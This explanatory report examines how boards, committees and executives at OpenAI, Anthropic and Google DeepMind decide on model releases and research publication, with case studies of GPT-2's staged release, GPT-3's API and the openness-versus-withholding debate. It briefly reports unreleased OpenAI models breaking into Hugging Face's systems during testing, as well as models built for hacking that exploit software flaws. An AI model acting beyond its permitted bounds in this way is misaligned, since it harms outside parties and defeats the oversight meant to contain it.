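# Board oversight of research publication and API release decisions at AI organisations

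## Who decides what an AI company publishes and releases

When an AI company has trained a new model and its researchers have written a paper about it, an executive normally decides whether people outside the company may use the model and read the paper. The board of directors, which is legally responsible for the company, could make both decisions itself but ordinarily makes neither.

A model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of data to perform a task, such as writing text and code or predicting the shape of a protein. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run or alter the model without asking the company that made it. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests over the internet to a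 model running on the developer's computers and receive answers. A developer can check who its API customers are and cut one of them off, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded or a paper describing its researchers' methods and results that people have read.

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) count decisions to release a model or publish research among a company's most important opportunities to reduce risk. A released model can fail or be misused, and readers can learn a dangerous method from a paper without ever using the model it describes.

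### From the research team to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a policy dating from April 2025, sets out how the company decides whether to release models that might lead to severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, or AI that improves itself. Staff test the model and describe what it can do in a Capabilities Report. If it crosses a threshold that OpenAI calls High, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections against that harm. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's safety leaders, reads the reports and judges how much risk remains. According to OpenAI's announcement of the policy, the group can recommend launch, more testing or stronger protections.

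The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the "go/no-go" decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership may decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot delay a launch by withholding its opinion. Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions.

Under this policy, the board comes last in the process, and a launch does not need its vote. A board committee sees how the process works and may review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. If the directors do nothing, the chief executive's approval stands, so their oversight depends largely on whether they learn of objectionable decisions in time to act.

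Some of this is out of date. The policy predates OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of that reorganisation, points out that the policy omits the power of the board's Safety and Security Committee to stop a deployment. Still, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, refers readers to the same chain for details of who decides. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unreleased OpenAI models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

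That break-in happened during testing, before there was a launch to approve. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly divides precautions among three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and deployment to outsiders. Someone has to approve each move to the next stage, but the public sees only the deployment.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, an internal forum called Launch Review approves the release of models, while separate reviews cover the applications Google builds on them. Google (2026) also described an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, on which senior managers sit with directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google presents the council as a complement to the launch reviews, which suggests that individual launches do not usually wait for the council to review them.

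Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes Risk Reports that explain why it is going ahead with a model. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must give their approval if the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already create. The trust is a body of outside trustees that elects most of the directors.

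Outsiders know much less about how papers get approved. The chain in OpenAI's policy covers deployments and doesn't make anyone responsible for approving papers. Schuett and colleagues expected most AI companies to have a policy on hazardous information (true information whose spread could cause harm), but they could name only one company, Conjecture, that had published its policy. Ordinarily the authors' managers read a draft, and lawyers or safety staff also read it if the subject requires it. Few papers are likely to reach a board member.

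### What directors do, and what they know

A board of directors has the highest authority in a company but does not run it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board selects and oversees the leadership team, above all the chief executive, and those leaders hire and manage everyone else. Boards also set strategic priorities and are responsible for overseeing risk. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explained in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that investors in young, venture-funded companies typically take board seats to protect their money. Boards there approve budgets, pay and stock options, and advise on large choices such as a sale of the company. Papers and model launches are not on that list, although nothing prevents a board from adding them.

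A board's strongest power is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of some 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and that within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. Even if dismissal always worked, it would be a poor way to decide whether a particular model should launch in a particular week. Directors who have no narrower way to intervene may lose their seats if they dismiss the chief executive.

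The directors' stated complaint was about information, which is a weakness of most boards. Many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them, as Schuett and colleagues observed. Boards still have good reason to include part-time directors, because a director who also works at the company reports to the chief executive whom the board is supposed to judge. Someone with a career elsewhere avoids this conflict and may know things the staff do not. Anthropic recruited Vas Narasimhan, who had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, partly for his experience of bringing powerful technology to people safely in a heavily regulated industry. Two recent additions to OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run other companies.

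A drawback of relying on outside directors is that they do not watch the tests or hear the researchers' arguments. Before launch, they know mostly what staff choose to tell them about a model. Schuett and colleagues concluded that a board needs an independent ally inside the company. Internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work, can fill that role, and an ethics board might add a second check.

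It is hard to judge from outside how well staffed and informed OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is. The group Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, which is made up of part-time directors, has its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. Because OpenAI discloses little on the subject, the committee may have known more than critics can see.

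### Four bodies called boards

Companies use the word "board" for bodies with very different powers. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive and overrule any manager.

A board committee is a few directors who do part of the full board's work on its behalf. It has as much authority as the board delegates, and its members can raise concerns directly with the other directors. The agreements that allowed OpenAI's reorganisation require the board of its operating company to have three committees, one each for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. The Safety and Security Committee belongs instead to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

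Members of staff review bodies, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, work on or near the models and know far more about them than most directors do. They also work under the management whose plans they review. Despite its name, the Deployment Safety Board, which examined risky OpenAI models before launch, ranked below the board of directors. A staff body can have great influence without any legal power. For example, DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures, according to Schuett and colleagues.

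Management may ignore an outside advisory board unless a contract or charter provides otherwise. Schuett and colleagues collected some discouraging examples. Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned, which was about the strongest action they could take. Meta's Oversight Board is an exception because its rulings bind the company, but they concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not model releases.

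Companies are still setting up such groups. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity practitioners, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). With any new body of this kind, it matters who appoints the members and whether management must follow their decisions.

### Nonprofits, companies and public benefit corporations

The goals directors are supposed to pursue when deciding on a release depend partly on the organisation's legal form. A nonprofit has no owners or shareholders, and its directors are responsible for pursuing the purpose stated in its founding documents.

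An ordinary company's stockholders elect its directors and expect them to look after the value of the shares. The company may also promise to do good, but the promise need not bind it. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalled that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share offering, and that the words had no legal force.

A public benefit corporation also has stockholders and seeks profit, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people whom the company's conduct affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explained the difference to Ortutay using Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an example. He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached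 their duties because it was so much higher than their advisers' valuation of the company. The public benefit form exists to let directors act on such concerns, so they have a stronger justification for holding back a profitable model for the public's sake. They also have wide discretion to launch it, because balancing these interests can support either decision, and experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has a lot of leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

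OpenAI combines two of these forms. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's stake as 26 per cent when the reorganisation closed in October 2025, slightly below Microsoft's stake of about 27 per cent. The Foundation controls the Group through special voting rights, which let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. The two boards have mostly the same members. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, votes only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's as an observer. The same is true of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom the Foundation appointed in September 2026.

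Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, ahead of its initial public offering. Under the structure in that filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven co-founders casts 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Co-founders Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, are both directors, and Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

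Google DeepMind is part of Google, which is owned by Alphabet, an ordinary publicly traded company. Alphabet's directors also oversee search, advertising, cloud computing and other businesses, so a model launch competes with these for their attention.

Any of these boards could insist on approving every model and paper, but it would either slow the company to the pace of board meetings or approve documents its members had no time to understand. Which of these decisions should directors make themselves, and what would they need to make them well?

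## What counts as a publication or a release

A board that wants to oversee releases and publications first has to define them. A release lets people outside the organisation use a model, and a publication gives them findings, methods or results. Until 2019, researchers who built language models (programs that predict and produce text) usually did both at once, putting the paper, the code and the trained model online together. Companies have since separated the two. They can sell access to a model while explaining little about how they made it, or describe a model at length without letting outsiders use it.

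### From secrecy to openness

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts models that generate text, images and other media into six levels of access. A fully closed model stays inside the organisation that built it. Hosted access lets people type requests into a website, and API access lets their own software send them. A downloadable model comes with its weights, and a fully open one also comes with its training data, code and documentation. The remaining level, staged release, is a way of moving along the scale, in which the developer releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm in between.

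Companies also choose who gets access to a model, and whether to publish a paper alongside the model or instead of it. The options differ in what outsiders gain and how much control the developer keeps.

| Option | What outsiders gain | What the developer can monitor | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | No use of the model | All use, if it keeps records | Everything |
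| Access for selected testers | A chance to find faults before launch | Every request, if the model stays on its computers | Future access, but not what testers have learned |
| Limited access for vetted customers | Use of the model for approved purposes | Who the customers are and what they ask for | One customer's access, or everyone's |
| Open API | Use by anyone who signs up, including in their own products | Requests and accounts, though a false identity can hide the real user | Accounts, features or the whole model, but not answers already given |
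| Downloadable weights | Freedom to run, study and alter the model | Very little after the download | Nothing that people have copied |
| Paper without methods | Knowledge of what the model can do | Public reactions | Nothing that people have read |
| Paper with methods | The means to check the work and repeat it | Only the repetitions that others announce | Nothing that people have read |

Internal deployment is not a release, because nobody outside the organisation can use the model. It can still hurt outsiders, as OpenAI's unreleased models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers can also announce a model while keeping it closed, as Google did with the image generator Imagen and DeepMind did with the language model Gopher. Solaiman pointed out that developers can hand-pick the samples they show in such cases, so outsiders may not learn much about the model's faults.

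Selected testers can look for those faults, but they depend on the developer's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on general-purpose models, proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Testers would have less reason to fear that the developer would cut them off for sharing unflattering results. Such a board would have a much narrower job than a board of directors, and it would have to be outside the company to be useful.

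In 2026 the US government helped choose the customers for limited releases. It asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, then its most powerful model, only for American organisations that the government had approved, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

Downloadable weights give the public only limited access to the largest models, because ordinary computers cannot run them. People with enough hardware, however, can remove content filters and other protections. Developers sometimes try to limit who may download a model, but Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical barrier because any recipient can pass the file on. Leaks can also disrupt a planned release. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days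 after the hosted release.

### Why a company can close an API but cannot recall a paper

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by treating a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does useful work. A developer that shares the file gives away both, but one that keeps it on its own computers can give people limited use of the tool without letting them inspect or copy the file.

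Shevlane named this arrangement structured access. The developer controls who may use the model and for what purpose. It must also stop users from altering or rebuilding the model, because a user who could do that could remove the other controls.

Withholding part of the information is a poor way to prevent misuse. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. People who found replacement code online got the full chatbot, including its offensive output, while everyone else got a model they couldn't use. Shevlane concluded that instructions for a technology with good and bad uses have no "sweet spot" at which readers know enough only for the good ones. A developer that shares too much cannot take the information back, and it has to decide what to share before seeing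 how people use the technology.

Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a company can close an API. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, it disabled both models for all customers and left its other models running. By 1 July it had restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). A company's own directors could order the same kind of closure.

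Even so, closing an API does not retrieve the answers customers have already received, and a competitor can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers regularly distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's complaint is partly commercial, but it also argued that the resulting models are unlikely to keep Claude's protections against misuse.

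Developers can make such copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), from October, gives an early estimate that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, says that in one of Anthropic's experiments a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8 per cent. Hiding the full reasoning made the copy worse, but it was still useful. Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by refusing the distillers' business.

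Closing an API therefore undoes only part of a release. The longer the model has been available, the more of its abilities may already have passed into other models, so directors who plan to "launch and watch" need to find out about problems early.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose, but it also repeated itself and sometimes wrote about impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On familiar topics, about half of its samples were reasonable.

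OpenAI published a technical paper and the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

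Many researchers disliked the decision. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of a popular AI programming library, was among those who called it fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, and that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected mainly to OpenAI's process. The company had let a few journalists use the full model but not academics, and it had published a list of bullet points instead of a rigorous risk assessment.

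EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, this means that a researcher who finds a flaw in a program keeps it secret until the maker has fixed it, and then publishes. With GPT-2, no one could fix society's vulnerability to believable fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing what it had withheld. EFF doubted that any single organisation could objectively assess the effects of its own work, and asked OpenAI to consult a wider group of experts before making such decisions again.

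Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that secrecy suits weapons better than tools of deception. Photoshop did little lasting damage because everybody knows that people fake photographs, and Zhang expected wide knowledge of text generators to protect people in the same way. If OpenAI still wanted a delay, Zhang argued, it should commit to a release date. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, defended the company, arguing that fakes had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Zhang's argument is also weaker against spam, which does harm through volume and lets a sender succeed by fooling only a few readers.

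In May OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and shared the two larger versions with selected partners. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI only then began to describe its plan as a "staged release". OpenAI now named the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could use each size to write coherent text, how soon others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses.

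The 774-million-parameter version followed in August. By then four universities and institutes were studying the full model under agreements with OpenAI, which partly addressed EFF's complaint about academics. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. OpenAI said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. It had also heard from more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2.

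Soon afterwards Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models, publicly released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2* puts the cost of the computing at about $50,000 and reports that the model performed similarly to OpenAI's on most of the texts tested. OpenAI's paper contained few details about how it had cleaned its training data, so the students built a substitute, OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that OpenWebText was downloaded close to 500,000 times a month.

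OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019. Readers had rated the credibility of its text at an average of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already released, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. One partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that people could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI nevertheless said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

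The nine-month delay allowed time for the partners' studies and for work on detecting machine-written text, which OpenAI's own detector could identify about 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI could not see what people did with the weights they had downloaded, so the lack of known misuse might mean that the delay worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the harm. The delay did not keep the technology scarce, and the Brown replication suggests that a paper can reveal much of what a company protects by withholding the weights.

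OpenAI thanked two of its board members, Greg Brockman and Tasha McCauley, for commenting on drafts of the February announcement. Commenting on a draft does not amount to approving a release, and the announcement does not mention a board vote.

### GPT-3 and the turn from paper to service

OpenAI handled GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, differently. It published a paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but, according to TechTalks, withheld the model and sold access through an API announced on 11 June. The API began as a free two-month trial for invited customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).

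OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the model's weights. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations had the skill and money to run such large models, so smaller businesses would benefit more from an API. An API would also let the company respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to open weights if the model "turns out to have harmful applications". Customers had to pass a review before their products went live. OpenAI asked who would use the product, how freely they could generate text and what the customer would do about abuse. The company promised to cut off uses such as harassment and spam.

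OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for this course, so the episode gives little idea of which it would have put first had they conflicted. It also changed what a release decision is. OpenAI had made four decisions about GPT-2's weights, one for each size, and could reverse none of them. With GPT-3 it had to keep deciding whom to admit, which products to approve and when to relax the rules. By September it had received tens of thousands of applications, and that month it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). A board can discuss a single launch at length but not thousands of individual customers, who together determine how far a model spreads.

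### Hard cases

A new interface to a model that people can already use counts as a release if it lets new people use the model. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 to the public through a website and added an API seven months later. The weights may have been the same, but the API let customers send requests automatically from their own software and build the model into products for people who had never heard of it. ChatGPT, a chat window on a model from an existing series, reached far more people than OpenAI's API had.

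Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, is harder to classify. A company can add it to an API long after launch. Even if no new customers arrive, existing ones can then make versions of the model that the company's staff never tested. Middlebury's propaganda models were fine-tuned copies of GPT-2. A company should treat the feature as a new release, because the evidence it used to approve the original model does not cover the altered ones. It can withdraw the feature later if the altered models stay on its own computers.

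A trial with a partner is also a release, however few people take part, because the partner is outside the organisation. Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India was a release by this definition. Whether the partner gets the weights matters more than the number of participants. OpenAI could end a trial that ran through its API, but after sharing GPT-2's weights with research partners, it had to rely on their promises and computer security.

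If a company cuts the price of its API and use grows tenfold, it has not released anything, because the same people could already use the same model. The risk may still have changed, since much misuse depends on volume. OpenAI worried that GPT-2 could be used to produce deceptive and abusive text "at scale", and a spammer who could not afford a million messages at the old price may be able to at the new one. Price can also serve as a safeguard. Xu reported that since September 2026 Anthropic has charged for certain requests that its filters block, partly to make repeated attempts at distillation expensive. A company that reviews only releases would miss a price cut, so it needs a separate rule for large increases in use.

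Developers often release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests that staff ran and the safeguards they added. Most of this helps outsiders judge the risks, but Solaiman observed that the information needed to assess a model overlaps with the information needed to copy it. A detailed account of a dangerous test may also teach readers how to do the dangerous thing. The system card is a publication even if it goes online at the same time as the API. Because the company cannot take it back, someone should review the card separately before approving the launch.

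## The case for openness and the case for withholding

A company that is thinking of holding back a paper or a model has to weigh the harm people might do with it against the good they might do. The argument for withholding rests on four premises:

1. The paper or model would help some people do serious harm.
2. The company could not undo the disclosure.
3. Those people would not soon get the same help elsewhere.
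4. The harm would outweigh what defenders, scientists and the public would gain.

An opponent of secrecy needs to defeat only one of these, and critics have gone after all four.

### Who could do harm with it

Publishing a dangerous method helps only some would-be attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explained in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that an attacker has to come across the research, understand it and have the resources to apply it. Unskilled attackers will usually fail at this, and the most skilled could have discovered the method themselves. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, who can use a method they could not have invented.

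Who benefits from a release depends on what the company shares. A new idea mainly helps experts who were already close to it. Working code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A company can reduce the risk of misuse by publishing an idea without the code, although other researchers often build the easy-to-use tools it left out.

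Critics of withholding argue that most harmful acts take many steps, and a paper or model supplies only a few of them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI writer Nathan Lambert applied this to Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only under restrictions. He noted that someone with a working attack on the Firefox browser still has to plant a website and wait for victims to visit it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. Lambert recalled his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights. He thought GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had since reached the same level. Anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and he had seen little public evidence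 of new harm.

"Black October", a wave of announcements of critical software flaws, followed. Lambert largely stood by his claim, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. A month or two without visible disaster was already weak evidence, since successful intruders have good reason to keep quiet.

The objection also gets weaker as models learn to carry out more of the steps themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 kept pace with a leading American model until step 11 and then stalled. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could complete attacks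 on networks with stronger security. Each success cost about $42, as Martin reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Real networks may be harder to attack, because the ones AISI used in July had no active defenders.

### Waiting and permanent secrecy

A company can correct a mistaken decision to withhold by publishing later, but it cannot take back a paper or downloaded weights. But delay can also do permanent damage. If hackers attack a hospital in March, a defensive tool released in June comes too late. This is a good reason to keep delays short and give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to publish everything at once, because the hackers would get the tool on the same day as the hospital.

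In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and let selected security partners use it in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be long enough to test safeguards, but it is hardly long enough for software makers around the world to fix the flaws such a model can exploit.

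### How soon others catch up

A company that withholds something its rivals are about to publish gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm. The Brown students who rebuilt GPT-2 made this point in 2019 with a single example. Several groups have since measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts the average lag of open-weight models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's July estimate for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

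Some evidence suggests that the true gap is wider. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, which developers cannot train their models to pass. In a joint British and American assessment in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent for hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it may have slightly underrated them.

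Mythos 5, which dates from June 2026, is the best test of the premise because Anthropic restricted access to it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks. Restriction had therefore kept that level of skill from the general public for about five months. Moonshot says it tried a compromise between openness and withholding by reducing the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The released model still roughly matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and it refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

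A lag of a few months can still be valuable. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models. The time helps only if defenders use it, so a company that withholds a model from defenders as well as attackers delays the harm without doing much to reduce it.

These figures may not apply to everything a company might withhold, for two reasons. First, they describe general abilities that many companies are racing to build, and an odd research finding that nobody else is looking for could stay secret much longer. Second, rivals may be catching up partly by copying. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.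 Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, the leading companies' releases helped to close the gap, because outsiders cannot distil a model they have no access to.

Shevlane and Dafoe went further and argued that researchers should ignore the prospect of someone else publishing and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every lab publishes because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true without anyone having made a decision about the harm. The rule is a good answer to a lab that is only guessing what its rivals will do. But Shevlane and Dafoe applied it even to work that adds little to existing papers, which seems too strict, because withholding a method does little good once anyone can read it elsewhere.

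Companies should also consider less capable attackers, or they will underestimate how much publication contributes to misuse. A government's intelligence service may well be able to build a system for producing propaganda without help, but many smaller groups could not.

### Attackers, defenders and the example of software

Even if publication helps attackers, it may help defenders more. The usual example is computer security, where publishing a flaw generally works if the maker first has a few weeks to repair it. Programmers can often write a repair quickly, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so publication helps them less than it seems to.

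Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that the case for disclosing software vulnerabilities also applies to their work. AI imitates things people do, so its misuse often exploits social habits instead of faulty code. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive over the telephone. The impersonation relied on people recognising one another by voice, which no software update can change. People could learn to distrust every call, but then they would distrust genuine ones too.

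Other fields differ in the same way. In 2003 a researcher published a method for deriving a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, so locksmiths had some reason to call him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because a uranium centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better shelter.

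A common reply is that defenders can use AI to detect AI. The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, published it partly so that others could build detectors. But when the team filtered Grover's articles with a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same. Even accurate detection can be impractical. To catch faked voices, a telephone company might have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag innocent ones.

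Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The main worries then were fake text and speech. Hacking has since become one of the most pressing worries, and defenders can at least respond to it by repairing the code. The comparison with software is therefore more relevant than it was, which strengthens the case for openness.

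Supporters of openness can point to an incident reported by Axios, in which OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face investigated with help from GLM-5.2 after safeguards stopped leading American models from assisting. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted alongside him in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do.

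The critic's point about speed now applies to software fixes as well. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes some time before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given the published fixes, worked backwards to the original flaws and built web pages that could read the files of anyone who visited with an unfixed browser. It succeeded against six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Security experts already knew about this interval, but an attacker can now rent computing power to do what used to take a specialist. Publishing a fix is safe only if it reaches users before an attack does, and in these experiments it would not have.

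The balance therefore depends on whether a defence exists, who has to adopt it, and how quickly they can. A company that cites the benefit to defenders should be able to name the defenders and explain what they would do with the information.

### What openness makes possible

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately considered only misuse and protection against it. They noted that publication also supports economic growth, scientific progress and public involvement in science, and that these benefits could justify publishing even when it helps attackers more than defenders.

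Outsiders need access to a company's research or models to check its claims. When a developer reports that a model is safe, it has chosen and run the tests itself and has a financial interest in the result. Independent researchers may ask questions that the developer did not think of or preferred to avoid. Publication also gives outsiders some idea of which projects a lab is pursuing, and it is hard to hold a lab to account without knowing this.

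Reproducing a result is a stricter test than reading the paper and finding it convincing. Other scientists need the methods, and often the code and data, to try it. Failed attempts are also useful, because they can reveal that the result depended on a detail the original team never noticed. Once researchers can reproduce the work, they can build on it.

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who want to find out how a model reaches its answers have to look at its internal workings, which an ordinary API does not show. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its research for this reason. Researchers inside the companies can also do such work, but their employers have a stake in what they find.

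Open weights also benefit people who don't read research papers. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. The hospital's software will keep working if the developer changes or retires the model, whereas Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026. Open-weight models can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Low prices make models more affordable for small businesses and universities, but also for attackers.

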